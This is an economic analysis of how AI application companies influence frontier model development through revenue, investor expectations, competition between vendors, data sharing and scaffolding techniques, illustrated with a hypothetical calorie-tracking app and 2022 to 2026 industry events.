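Their theoretical model makes the reason easy to see. Let π be the yearly profit from owning the best drug in a category, *r* the interest rate, *z* the yearly research spending of rivals and δ the number of innovations per dollar of research. Rivals replace the best drug at a rate of δ*z* a year, so owning it is worth π / (*r* + δ*z*). Firms keep starting research until a dollar spent on it brings in just a dollar of expected value, which happens when δπ / (*r* + δ*z*) = 1. Rearranging gives

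*z* = π − *r*/δ.

An extra dollar of yearly profit produces an extra dollar of yearly research, because new firms enter until they can no longer gain by entering. Higher interest rates reduce research even when sales stay the same.

Later work found a much weaker response. In *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, Dubois, De Mouzon and colleagues estimated how the number of new chemical entities (drugs with a new active ingredient) for each class of disease changes with expected spending on treatment. Their preferred elasticity is about 0.25, which implies about 2.4% more new drugs when a market grows by 10%, compared with about 10% more under Acemoglu and Linn's result.

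The same growth in demand for AI could have an effect outside this range. Drug companies can hire more chemists, but the supply of chips and electricity limits how fast AI research can grow, so extra money partly drives up prices. A count of new drugs is also a poor measure of how good each one is. Acemoglu and Linn note that the additional drugs might be less valuable than the others, and 10% more compute does not make a model 10% more capable in any obvious sense. On the other hand, AI developers can respond faster. A new drug typically takes 10 to 15 years from research to approval, while Anthropic's run rate went from $5bn to $81bn in little more than a year. I put more weight on the lower elasticity for small changes in sales over a year or two, when chips are hard to get, and on proportional growth over longer periods.

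Models of AI and the economy, such as Epoch AI's GATE (2025), mostly leave out how investors learn from sales. In GATE, investment buys compute, and compute and better algorithms let AI take over a growing share of the tasks in the economy. A single far-sighted decision-maker divides the resulting output between consumption and further investment. In the basic version of the model, this decision-maker already knows how much future AI will be worth, and therefore invests heavily before the revenue arrives. A calorie app could add a little to output, but the decision-maker would learn nothing from its sales. GATE is useful for studying what level of investment would be best, but it leaves out most of the route by which a product company could influence how much is invested.

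When Anthropic's sales were small, it spent more on research than customers' payments could cover, and when sales grew, it built up a large reserve. This history fits neither the assumption that developers can spend only in proportion to what they sell nor the opposite assumption. Investors seem to hold a long-run view and revise it when new financial accounts come out.

### The launch of ChatGPT

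The best-known case of a product changing investors' minds is ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched on 30 November 2022. OpenAI had finished training the underlying model, from its GPT-3.5 series, early that year, and had been selling companies access to the previous generation, GPT-3, since 2020. A free website for talking to such a model was new to most people.

The New York Times reported in December 2022 that Google's managers had responded to ChatGPT's debut by declaring a "code red" and moving teams onto AI products. In January 2023 Microsoft announced a new investment in OpenAI, which press reports put at $10bn. Nearly three years later, Reuters still traced the boom in AI investment to ChatGPT's debut. US startup funding rose by 75.6% in the first half of 2025, largely because of AI.

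We can only infer how much sooner stronger models arrived as a result. Some of the most important steps came before ChatGPT's launch. OpenAI finished training GPT-4, its next major model, in August 2022, and the Wall Street Journal reported in October that Microsoft was in advanced talks to invest more in OpenAI. Without ChatGPT, some other chatbot would probably have had a similar reception within a year or two. Still, Google reorganised its plans within weeks of the launch, and an investment boom that starts a year earlier can plausibly bring later models forward by months.

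ChatGPT is weaker evidence about companies that build on other people's models, because a frontier developer launched it. Jasper, which sold a writing tool that ran on GPT-3, raised $125 million at a valuation of $1.5bn in October 2022. Its success presumably helped persuade some investors that language models could earn money, but it set off nothing like the response to ChatGPT. OpenAI had been selling access to another model in the GPT-3.5 series since early 2022, so a product company could have launched a popular chatbot first. The case therefore shows that a product can affect the whole field, but that this rarely happens.

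### Whether the capital would have come anyway

A sceptic could reply that AI developers already have more money than they can use, or that investors are betting on far stronger AI and care little about revenue from applications. Anthropic's reserves support the first point. At the end of June, the company had more cash than any non-bank company except Google and Berkshire Hathaway, according to Understanding AI. It then raised another $105bn in an oversubscribed offering.

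The large cloud companies have even more to spend, and most of it comes from businesses such as advertising and online shopping. The AZB's *Wall Street Sell-Off Hits AI Stocks as Investors Question Big Tech Spending* (2026) cites an estimate by Capital Economics, a research firm, that Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Alphabet (Google's parent) accounted for more than a third of all capital spending by S&P 500 companies over the previous year. The News International's *US tech stocks tumble as AI spending jitters spark market sell-off* reports that Meta raised its planned spending for 2026 to between $135bn and $145bn even though its profit had fallen short of expectations. Meta's shares fell by nearly 7%, but investors' disapproval hadn't yet changed the plan.

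But these reserves are small compared with the companies' plans. Anthropic's cash at the end of June and its proceeds in November come to about $237bn, roughly a quarter of its commitments. Google announced plans to raise $80bn for its AI build-out, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), and John Higgins of Capital Economics thinks the cloud companies' growing reliance on outside finance has made investors more cautious. The Korea Times reports that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said he would like the company to borrow in future. Lenders don't share in the profits if AI turns out to be worth trillions, so they want steady revenue that will cover the interest. Sales to ordinary businesses should therefore matter more as developers borrow more.

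The cloud companies' spending also depends partly on the market for applications. Amazon and Google build data centres expecting Anthropic to pay to use them, as it has promised to do. Anthropic made that promise because it expects its own customers to keep buying. A product company that buys from Anthropic can therefore support this spending even if Amazon and Google have never heard of it.

The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026 allows a partial test of whether investors respond to sales. In early October, prospective buyers of Anthropic's shares thought the company could be worth up to $2tn, according to The Paypers. After Anthropic briefed them on its finances later that month, they lowered their estimate to between $1.4tn and $1.5tn. Third-quarter revenue had grown by about 45% over the previous quarter, after more than doubling the quarter before. Information about the company's finances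 therefore seems to have reduced its expected value by at least $500bn within weeks, which would be unlikely if investors ignored sales.

It isn't clear how much of that fall was due to revenue, because costs had also risen and AI shares were already weakening. Mowshowitz gives a much smaller figure, saying that prediction markets lowered Anthropic's expected value by only about 4% on the revenue news. He thinks the change was small because people already knew its models had been through a bad period.

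The largest single fall came on 5 November, for a different reason. The Democrats had just won large victories in the midterm elections, and investors feared that new state governors would delay data centres. The Nasdaq 100, an index of large technology companies, dropped by 6.4%, or $2.5tn, as Ya Libnan's *Investors wipe $2.5 trillion off Nasdaq as blue tsunami prompts AI fears* (2026) reports. Analysts at the bank UBS estimate in The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) that construction pauses could put about 30% of the US capacity expected in 2028 at risk. No plausible change in the number of calorie apps could matter as much. Smaller companies that rent out chips were also struggling to borrow after interest rates rose in late summer, and the cost of insuring the debt of one of them, CoreWeave, reached a record.

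After that day, some investors were discussing a valuation for Anthropic as low as $1.1tn. Two weeks later, the company sold more shares than it had planned, at a price above its original range. Mint had reported in October that Anthropic hoped to sell roughly $100bn of shares, and the total came to $107bn, including the private sale and the shares of existing owners. Investors' estimates of Anthropic's value had shifted by hundreds of billions of dollars, but the company still raised about as much cash as it had wanted. The shares closed 17% above the offer price on the first day, but that gain went to the people who held them and didn't add to Anthropic's cash.

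It is also hard to find a leading developer that has reduced its actual spending on frontier models because applications sold badly. OpenAI and Anthropic both increased their spending through years of heavy losses. Among smaller developers, the nearest case is Inflection AI, which raised $1.3bn in 2023 and trained its own large models for a chatbot called Pi. Pi was never a commercial success. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of Inflection's three founders and most of its staff, and the remaining company turned to selling AI to other businesses. Poor sales ended Inflection's attempt to compete at the frontier, but its researchers went on to do similar work at Microsoft, a richer company.

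This record covers only a few years, in which total AI revenue grew very fast, so nobody has seen what frontier developers would do if sales across the sector stopped growing for two years. In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies laid fibre-optic cable ahead of demand, then cut their investment sharply when the revenue failed to appear. With $900.9bn of commitments and $81bn of annual sales, Anthropic could face the same problem. The contracts and Anthropic's cash would delay any cut but couldn't prevent one.

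### How much capital a dollar of sales brings

Suppose again that a startup spends $1 million a year on Claude. At the ratios of November 2026, its purchases correspond to $18.5 million of Anthropic's valuation and $1.3 million of the cash Anthropic raised. The $1.3 million is close to an upper limit for that fundraising. It would require the valuation to rise in proportion to sales and Anthropic to sell about 7% of itself at any price. If Anthropic instead sells only enough shares to raise a fixed amount of cash, a higher valuation brings in no extra capital and just means that existing shareholders give up a smaller part of the company.

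The steady 7% in the table supports the high figure, and the autumn of 2026 supports the low one. A reasonable guess is that the startup's purchases add $100,000 to $500,000 of capital that Anthropic eventually spends on compute. About two-thirds of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went on training, research and internal use, so about $70,000 to $330,000 of this capital would go to research. Anthropic would raise this money once, and would raise more later only if the startup's purchases also affected the next fundraising. The startup's payments fund up to about $405,000 of research compute every year. A customer in 2026 therefore probably adds less to research compute through investors' expectations than through its payments.

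In 2025, the investment that sales attracted was worth more to Anthropic than the margin on those sales. At the margins of early 2025, a startup that spent $1 million a year on Claude left Anthropic with about $120,000 after serving costs. In September, investors supplied $2.6 million for each $1 million of Anthropic's annualized revenue. Even if only a tenth of that capital depended on sales, it came to $260,000, about twice what Anthropic kept from the startup's spending in a year.

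## How competition between product companies affects the models vendors build

A new product company can also affect AI development by changing what its rivals buy. Suppose the calorie app launches in a market where one older app has had no competitors. To keep its users, the older app may pay for a more accurate model, or switch vendors if its current one has nothing better to sell. Vendors that expect to lose customers this way have a reason to spend more on research. The founder could then speed up AI even if she bought the cheapest model, because her competitor bought a better one.

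Competition between product companies leads vendors to build stronger models only under several conditions. A new app must threaten to take users from an older one. Those users must notice when an app runs on a better model, and care about that more than about price or design. The older app's company must be able to change models without rebuilding its product. Vendors must stand to lose enough business to change their plans, and must respond with stronger models instead of discounts.

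Vendors also sell the same models to everyone, so if a stronger model gives the older app an advantage, the newcomer can buy that model right away. Competition can still push both companies to upgrade, because an app that kept the old model would lose users, but neither is ahead once both have upgraded. The vendor gains the most, since both companies now pay for its more expensive model.

Competition can increase the use of AI even when no app upgrades to a better model. Suppose model calls cost an app $1 per user per month. An app with no rivals might charge $10, and a rival might force the price down to $4. More people would subscribe, so the vendor would sell more calls and earn more revenue, but those extra sales would give it no particular reason to improve its models.

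### How readily customers change vendors

Much of the evidence on switching comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software access to hundreds of models through a single API. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) combines OpenRouter's usage figures with records of firms that bought models through Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Two of the four economists work at Microsoft and one has a post at Amazon. Both companies resell models and own stakes in developers.

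On OpenRouter, the most popular model usually held first place for only a few months. Anthropic, Google and xAI each led the market at some point in 2025, and none of the ten most popular models in December existed in February.

But market shares can change without customers moving between vendors. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of the previous Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new one rose, while use of rival models hardly changed. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash grew quickly without visibly taking business from anyone. Successful releases therefore seem to have led mostly to upgrades by the vendor's own customers or to new uses of AI. Demirer and colleagues looked at about 20 days on either side of each launch, so they would have missed a switch by a company that spent three months testing a replacement.

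Such testing can be expensive. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us* notes that users often stay with older models even on OpenRouter, where switching is easy, perhaps because companies have built their software around a particular model. Instructions that work well with one model can fail with another. The calorie app would have to check a new model on thousands of photographs before using it for customers.

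On Azure, the share of firms that used more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to almost 50% in mid-2025. Most of these firms still sent over 90% of their usage to a single model, which the economists interpret as experimentation. Azure sold mainly OpenAI's models at the time, so its records provide little evidence about loyalty to a vendor. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025), an earlier study of OpenRouter, found much more mixing of models in the coding tools Cline and Roo Code. But those tools let each programmer choose a model, so the mixing may just reflect programmers' different preferences.

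Spending moved between vendors on a larger scale in 2026, shifting towards Anthropic in the first months of the year. Axios' *The AI spending flip* (2026) reports that among companies buying AI tools for the first time, Anthropic's share of spending rose from 40% in early December to over 73% in mid-March, with OpenAI as its main rival. The data come from Ramp, a finance startup that can see what its business customers buy.

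The movement then reversed. Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is Heating Up* reports an OpenRouter analysis of about 120,000 companies that use the two developers' tools. Anthropic's share of their spending on the two fell from three-quarters at the start of the year to about half in September. Many of these companies are AI startups, so the figures are more relevant to product companies than a survey of large employers would be. Neither Ramp nor OpenRouter sells a frontier model of its own, though OpenRouter earns fees on the calls it handles and benefits when customers want several vendors.

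Some customers switched readily, but not because they had found a more capable model, so the reasons they gave fit the argument less well. David Zhu, who runs Reevo, a startup that sells software for sales teams, told the newspaper that his company was shifting from Anthropic to OpenAI to cut costs and depend less on one developer. Some Claude users disliked the restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Quartz (2026) reports that Lindy, another AI startup, moved all its traffic from Claude to the cheaper DeepSeek and expected to save millions of dollars.

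### Whether customers pay for the strongest model

Customers have clearly moved to better models over a year or two. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the price of a model as good as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years. Customers could have kept the same quality and saved nearly all their money, but the average price they paid per token stayed roughly constant during 2025 because they kept moving to newer models.

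The economists measured quality with an index that combines eight tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming. The median score, weighted by the tokens each model handled, rose from 0.30 in January to 0.44 in December. In *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, asator quotes the economists' conclusion, from a later journal version of their paper, that firms "are upgrading to more capable models as prices fall".

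Yet most customers didn't buy the strongest model available. In December 2025 the best models scored above 0.7, while about 90% of tokens went to models that scored 0.6 or less. Sales of these weaker models can still help pay for frontier research, because developers often train a very capable model and then use its answers to train a smaller, cheaper one.

Price matters too, but its effect is hard to measure because better models tend to cost more and also attract more use. *State of AI* (2026), an industry report based on OpenRouter data, finds that a 10% lower price goes with only 0.5% to 0.7% more usage. That comparison mixes strong and weak models, so it would understate how much customers respond to price.

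Demirer and colleagues dealt with this problem by looking at open-weight models, which many hosting companies sell at different prices. The model is the same at every host, so differences in its quality can't explain differences in sales. Their equation has the form

log(tokens) = β × log(price) + controls,

where β is the elasticity, and the controls include the host's speed and separate baselines for each model on each day and for each pairing of model and host. They estimate β at −1.11, so a host that cuts its price by 1% gets about 1.1% more tokens. Without the baselines, the estimate is only −0.55. Some of the response comes from OpenRouter's own software, which sends requests to cheaper hosts unless the customer chooses one.

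A similar figure for quality would be more useful here. It would measure how many customers a vendor gains by improving its model while prices and rival models stay the same. But this is hard to estimate, because developers usually release a new model alongside new features and publicity, and nobody knows whether a rise from 0.3 to 0.4 on the index is worth as much to customers as a rise from 0.6 to 0.7. The existing evidence shows that customers want better models, but not how much business a vendor would lose by improving its own more slowly.

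Higher bills have made some customers more selective. Matan Grinberg's company, Factory, makes software that picks the most cost-effective model for each request. In Axios' *CEOs go bargain hunting for AI* (2026), he says many tasks don't need Opus, one of Anthropic's stronger models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 range, released in summer 2026, included cheaper models for such customers. A product company that competes on price can therefore push vendors to make their models more efficient. This may also help the vendors' research, since methods that make a model cheaper to run can free up chips for training.

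### Coding, legal work and calories

The value of a stronger model depends on what mistakes cost. Suppose a programmer's time costs $100 an hour and she loses an hour whenever an AI coding tool gets a job wrong. If a stronger model succeeds 80% of the time instead of 70%, it saves $10 per job on average. It is worth using even if its calls cost $5 per job instead of $1. Her employer therefore has a good reason to prefer a tool that offers the stronger model, and competing tools have to offer it too.

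OpenRouter's figures mostly fit this account. In the 30 days to early December 2025, programming had the highest average model score of any category, 0.51, compared with 0.32 for translation. Programmers there moved to each new version of Claude Sonnet soon after its release. But in late August, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which it promoted as fast and cheap, and it replaced Claude as the most popular model for programming. Evidently, a model good enough for routine edits can win many coding customers without being the strongest.

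In legal work, a better model and the software around it both help. Sacra's *Anthropic legal plugin pressures Harvey* reports that Harvey, which sells AI software to law firms, dropped its own legal model after general models from frontier developers beat it on a benchmark of legal tasks. Lawyers using Harvey therefore benefit directly when those developers improve their models.

In September 2026, OpenAI launched Astra for Law, which combines its GPT-6 Astra model with legal settings and a search index of cases and statutes. OpenAI tested it on 200 questions about US law, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's Astra for Law*. GPT-6 Astra got 38.7% right with ordinary web search and 54% with the legal tools. These are the vendor's own results, but the 15-percentage-point gain came without a new underlying model. A legal software company under pressure from rivals could get a similar gain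 from a better search index. Stronger models could also help with the 46% of questions that Astra for Law still got wrong.

Legal users on OpenRouter paid an average of $0.16 per million input tokens, slightly less than translators and far less than the $1.40 paid by companies using models for search-engine marketing. That seems low for a profession in which mistakes are expensive, but the figures may leave out Harvey and its rival Legora, which buy from OpenAI through its API. OpenRouter's customers are mostly app developers and startups.

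A stronger model helps the calorie app less. A photograph doesn't show how much oil went into a sauce, and better reasoning can't recover the amount. Most users can't check the estimate, so they are more likely to notice whether the app is quick and pleasant to use. Many will choose it because a friend recommended it or they saw an advertisement.

Price competition may even push the calorie app towards a weaker model. At 0.6 cents per meal, a user who photographs three meals a day costs the app 54 cents a month in model calls. A model at a tenth of that price would save 49 cents, or about 10% of revenue if the app charges $5 a month. The app could use that money to advertise or to lower its price. A new calorie app therefore gives vendors a reason to make cheap models that can recognise food, but very little reason to build a stronger frontier model.

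### How coding tools came to matter

Coding is the best case for the argument that product companies speed up model development. Microsoft's GitHub previewed Copilot in June 2021. It ran on Codex, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on public code. A year later, GitHub began charging individuals $10 a month, and many programmers paid. But Microsoft was already an investor in OpenAI and had worked with it on Copilot, so this wasn't a case of an independent company putting pressure on a model developer.

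Cursor fits the argument more closely. Anysphere launched it in 2023 as a code editor built around other companies' models. Users could choose between models from several developers, so a developer could win business within Cursor by offering a model that wrote better code. In February 2025, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which it promoted for its coding ability, together with a preview of Claude Code. OpenAI launched a competing tool that spring and reused the name Codex. The Decoder's *The AI industry's platform trap* reports that Claude Code eventually earned more than either Cursor or Copilot.

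By 2026, competition for business customers was affecting how OpenAI used its chips. PBS's *OpenAI focuses on business users amid competition with rival Anthropic* describes a memo in which Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, told employees that Anthropic's focus on coding "gave them an early wedge". OpenAI also gave up its video app, Sora. Sarah Friar, its chief financial officer, explained in WTOP News' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI shifts its focus to business users amid Anthropic pressure* (2026) that the company needed to make sure its next model, which was for professional work, had "enough compute".

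This is unusually direct evidence that a developer can respond to lost sales by putting more compute into a stronger model. However, OpenAI and Anthropic were competing for customers, many of whom wanted AI for their own staff. Part of the effect was also only to move compute from video to office work.

OpenAI and Anthropic had their own reasons to train models to program. OpenAI built the original Codex model before any independent coding startup was buying much from it. Programming also suits reinforcement learning because a computer can check the results. Claude Code began as a tool for Anthropic's own engineers. A company that hopes to use AI to build better AI would want a model that can program even if it had no customers.

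Frontier developers would therefore almost certainly have pursued coding without Cursor. Cursor and similar companies probably led them to do it somewhat sooner and on a larger scale, by showing how much programmers would pay and by supplying substantial revenue. It seems plausible that these companies together advanced the models' coding ability by a few months, though no available evidence isolates their effect. The tenth coding tool to launch would have contributed much less than the early ones.

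### Vendors that compete with their customers

Once a product company has shown that people will pay for something, its model vendor may start selling the same thing. At the end of January 2026, Anthropic released plug-ins for several kinds of office work, including one that reviews contracts and sorts non-disclosure agreements. AI Central's *Anthropic Just Went After Its Own Customers* reports that within days, shares in Thomson Reuters fell about 16% and shares in RELX, which owns the legal database company LexisNexis, fell 14%. The plug-ins were modest, free templates that customers had to adapt, so investors seem to have worried more about what Anthropic would release next.

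Entering the product market can increase a vendor's incentive to improve its models. Suppose a better coding model would be worth $100 million to users, and a vendor that sells it only through an API can collect $40 million of that. The vendor won't spend more than $40 million to build it. If selling its own coding tool lets the vendor collect $80 million, it may be willing to spend up to that much. In Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's terms, the vendor underinvests less because it captures more of the benefit. A startup can therefore influence AI development by discovering a valuable market, even if its vendor later takes most of that market.

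A vendor that enters its customers' markets also gives them a reason to leave. In April, Anthropic launched Claude Design, which overlapped with the products of its partner Figma, a design software company. According to Mint's *A backlash against Anthropic is brewing in Silicon Valley*, startup founders and software executives said they began turning to cheaper models after Anthropic released such products. If they did, Anthropic's entry reduced some of the payments that fund frontier research. *Does Anthropic want to eat your business?* (2026), a newsletter from the Canadian news site BetaKit, points out that three of the loudest critics, Alex Karp, David Sacks and Chamath Palihapitiya, have interests in Anthropic's competitors.

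Spellbook, a Toronto company that makes software for reviewing contracts, reportedly moved spending from Anthropic to OpenAI after Anthropic entered the legal market. OpenAI was already a familiar vendor to Spellbook. SiliconANGLE (2025) had described Spellbook's product as running on OpenAI's GPT-5 more than three months before Anthropic's legal plug-in appeared, and Spellbook's marketing page *Get Claude for Law* advertises both Claude and GPT-5. Moving requests between the two would have been easier than adopting a new vendor, and a move in response to a rival product would not have rewarded OpenAI for having a better model.

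The plug-in doesn't seem to have hurt Spellbook's sales. In Sacra's *AI Headlines Lifted Spellbook Demos*, Spellbook says that its weekly product demonstrations for lawyers rose from about 200 in December to 450 after the news about Claude. BetaKit's *Spellbook looks to scoop up legal AI competitors* reports the chief executive's claim that revenue had tripled in a year. Spellbook has an interest in reporting strong sales, but investors were also still keen on legal AI. The Law Gazette reported that Harvey was in talks to raise money at a valuation of $11bn. In Semafor's *The mistrust of AI labs bubbles over*, an Anthropic executive made a similar point about programming, saying that "Claude Code didn't kill Replit and Cursor."

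Many legal companies have responded by adding vendors. Legal Geek's *AI game plans* reports that Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis, which already used OpenAI's models, announced closer links with Claude in early 2026. Once a company has connected a second vendor, it can move business between the two more quickly when either releases a better or cheaper model. Vendors that compete with their customers may therefore increase the competition they face.

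### Whether a monopolist would invest as much

Someone thinking of founding a product company might reply that staying out of the market would make no difference, because a rival with a monopoly would invest just as heavily in technology. The usual example is Bell Labs, where researchers working for AT&T, the American telephone monopoly, invented the transistor in 1947. AT&T could recover research costs through telephone charges, so it could afford work that might take decades to pay off.

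The economist Joseph Schumpeter argued in 1942 that a large firm with market power has the money for research and can expect to keep the reward. In a perfectly competitive market, he argued, a firm earns too little to pay for much research, and rivals soon copy whatever it invents. But Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that a monopolist has less to gain from an invention than a competitive firm does, because part of the new profit only replaces profit the monopolist was already making.

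A small example shows Arrow's point. Suppose customers buy 100 − *P* units when the price is *P* dollars, and an invention reduces the cost of making each unit from $60 to $50. A monopolist would earn $400 before the invention and $625 after it, a gain of $225. If many firms compete, the price before the invention is $60 and none of them makes a profit. If one of them alone owned the invention, it could charge just under $60, sell about 40 units and earn almost $400. The competitive firm therefore has nearly twice as much to gain from the invention as the monopolist, provided that its rivals can't use it.

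Philippe Aghion and four co-authors found in 2005 that both accounts could be right at different levels of competition. They compared profit margins with patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, across British manufacturing industries from 1973 to 1994. Innovation was highest at intermediate levels of competition. They argued that firms with similar technology innovate to escape competition from each other, and stronger competition makes escape more valuable. But a firm far behind may give up, because intense competition leaves it little profit even if it catches up. A later study of American firms by Aamir Hashmi found a mildly negative relationship between competition and innovation, so the pattern may not hold everywhere.

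These theories concern firms that create new technology themselves, so they apply much more directly to Anthropic and OpenAI than to two calorie apps that buy from them. The leading developers have been close rivals since 2024, and the top position on the quality index has changed often, so Aghion's account suggests that more competition between them would increase their research. In September 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic was considering an extra model release because GPT-6 Astra was gaining business customers. But a new calorie app doesn't increase the number of frontier developers competing with each other.

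Google resembles Bell Labs more than any product company does. Profits from search advertising paid for years of AI research, as Schumpeter would have predicted. Consistent with Arrow's argument, Google didn't release a chatbot widely until after ChatGPT, perhaps partly because a chatbot threatened the searches that brought in those profits.

A monopolist in calorie apps would have little reason to buy a stronger model if its users had nowhere else to go. Competition could make an app upgrade sooner, but only if users cared about the difference. A monopolist would also be a larger customer, which might give it more influence over vendors than a hundred small apps. It could offer to move all its business at once, or ask a vendor to improve food recognition as a condition of staying. It might just as easily ask for a discount, which a vendor can offer without improving its model. The Information's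 *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* reports that Anthropic's hard line on discounts gave OpenAI an opening with large customers.

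## Data, techniques and tools that product companies pass upstream

Product companies can offer model developers data, techniques and tools as well as money. Users of a calorie app, for example, photograph their meals and correct the model's estimates, typing 250 grams of rice where it estimated 150. Each correction is a labelled example of the kind that developers pay people to produce. The app's programmers may also find ways to get better answers from the same model. Some other products help the people who build models do their work.

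### What vendors may do with customers' data

By late 2025, the main vendors had adopted terms that keep most of what product companies send through an API out of training. OpenAI has promised since March 2023 not to train on API customers' data unless they opt in, and Anthropic's commercial terms rule out training on customers' content. Google may use prompts and answers from the free tier of its Gemini API to improve its products, but not those from the paid tier.

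The terms for consumers are looser. OpenAI trains on ordinary ChatGPT conversations unless the user turns that setting off. In August 2025 Anthropic began asking consumers whether it could train on their chats, and it keeps the chats of those who agree for up to five years. A dieter who shows her lunch to ChatGPT therefore gives OpenAI training data by default, but not if she uses an app built on OpenAI's API instead. If the app draws people away from ChatGPT, OpenAI gets less data.

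Product companies can choose to share more data. In 2025 OpenAI gave free daily tokens to API customers who let it train on their requests. A startup short of cash might accept, but a company that handles contracts or medical records has usually promised its own customers not to allow training on their data. A company that sells a coding tool has another reason to refuse, since its model vendor probably sells a competing tool.

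The most useful data often never reaches the vendor. The calorie app, for example, stores its users' corrections in its own database. Coding tools send the vendor more of this data, because the next request often contains the error message from the model's last attempt, but the terms still bar the vendor from training on it.

Model vendors can learn from customers without training on their data. They read complaints, and before a release they often let a few large customers try the new model and ask where it fails. Developers of small apps report problems through a support form instead. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it offered earlier API access to people who contributed good tests to a public collection.

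A good test may be the most valuable thing a product company can give developers, because it defines success and lets them measure progress towards it. In 2024 Sierra, which sells customer-service agents built on other companies' models, published τ-bench. The test measures whether a model can help a simulated customer of a shop or an airline while following the company's rules. Anthropic and OpenAI both later reported their models' scores on it. But few product companies publish anything that developers adopt so widely, and a calorie app's private test of 1,000 photographs would show a developer little about a model's abilities outside food.

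### The data flywheel

Founders often tell investors that they have a "data flywheel", in which more users produce more data, the data improves the product, and the better product attracts more users. If the data also improved the vendor's AI model, every successful app would add to AI capabilities. In the best-developed economic model of the flywheel, however, the learning happens outside the vendor's AI model.

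*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026) describes a developer, a "deployer" that adapts the developer's model for its own users, and a rival developer that arrives later. In the first period, the developer sets a fee and decides how much to publish about its model. The deployer then adapts the model and, as people use the product, learns where the model fails and how best to instruct it. In the second period, the deployer either stays or moves to the rival. The deployer's experience makes the first developer's models cheaper to adapt, but not the rival's.

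As an invented example, suppose adapting any model from scratch costs $100,000. Experience saves the deployer $40,000 on the next model from the same family, and published tools would save it $30,000 on the rival's model. Staying then costs $60,000 and switching costs $70,000, so at equal fees the rival must offer something worth at least $10,000 more. Xu and colleagues hold the quality of the underlying models fixed, so the flywheel makes the deployer better at using a model without improving the model itself.

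This kind of learning can still affect the developer. When it is strong, the developer in Xu and colleagues' model charges less at first so that the deployer builds up experience and stays, and the developer collects the revenue later. Lock-in also weakens the pressure customers put on vendors by threatening to leave. Neither effect clearly speeds up research. In an extension where the deployer can take its experience to a rival, the first developer has a harder time keeping it as a customer, and the pressure returns.

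Other economists have modelled a flywheel in which usage data improves the algorithm itself, which is closer to what founders usually mean by the term. This fits ChatGPT, whose users supply training data to the company that trains the model. When a product company buys access to a model through an API, the vendor's terms mostly keep its users' data out of training.

### What scaffolds add to a fixed model

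Techniques pass upstream more easily than data, because no contract stops a developer from reading about them on its customers' blogs. Most techniques that product companies discover concern scaffolds. When asked to fix a bug, a bare model reads the description and some of the code, then writes an answer in one go. A scaffold lets the same model search the rest of the code, run the program's tests, read the error messages and try again. If each attempt independently has a 50% chance of success and the tests catch every failure, the model will fix the bug within three attempts 87.5% of the time. The gain is smaller in practice because attempts tend to repeat the same mistakes, but it requires no change to the model's parameters.

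Several recent experiments keep the model fixed and change only the scaffold. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) used questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. Claude Opus's accuracy varied by up to 28 percentage points depending on the scaffold. At the harder level, Anthropic's most capable model gained the most from structured scaffolds, contrary to Starace's prediction that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds. *Mingbird* (2026), which summarises this work, describes the design as five models in three scaffolds and lists another study in which the ranking of frontier models reversed from one scaffold to another.

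Small samples exaggerate some of these gaps. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tests three models in four scaffolds on 15 of τ-bench's shop tasks. GPT-4o solved ten tasks in one scaffold and six in another, so the 27-point gap is a difference of only four tasks, with each task run once per scaffold. Other gaps are large because one scaffold is poorly suited to the task. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-agent, a scaffold designed for repairing code, and 34% in a general-purpose one.

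Scaffolds matter partly because they lead a model towards different strategies. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) examines a test in which models reproduce published scientific results by running the original code. In OpenAI's Codex tool, models repaired the existing code directly 82% of the time, compared with 49% in a scaffold called CORE-Agent. On 26 tasks where agents had tried both repairing and rewriting the code, direct repairs succeeded 96% of the time and rewrites 68%.

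A scaffold can even make up for a model's smaller size. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), AI models wrote scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini, which averaged 48.8% on four benchmarks without one. With the best scaffold, it beat the larger GPT-5.4, which had no scaffold, on all four. If models can write good scaffolds for other models, a product company's skill at building them will also become less scarce.

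Newer models often match these gains. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) compares scores at fixing real bugs in open-source software. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 33.6% with SWE-agent and 53.6% with PatchPilot, a more specialised scaffold. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 52.8% with mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model little more than a command line, and Claude Opus 4.5 got 76.8% with the same scaffold. So upgrading the model once gave nearly the same improvement as the specialised scaffold, and later upgrades gave much more. However, Anthropic sold two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet under the same name, which may account for some of the 20-point gap between SWE-agent and PatchPilot, and newer models may have seen some of the bugs in training.

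Older estimates express such gains as equivalent increases in training compute. In December 2023, Tom Davidson and three co-authors calculated that most of the techniques they reviewed, which included fine-tuning as well as scaffolds, improved benchmark scores as much as training with over five times the compute would have. For some techniques the multiple was above 20. The models they studied had not yet been trained to use tools or reason at length, so these multiples shouldn't be applied to a scaffold built in 2026.

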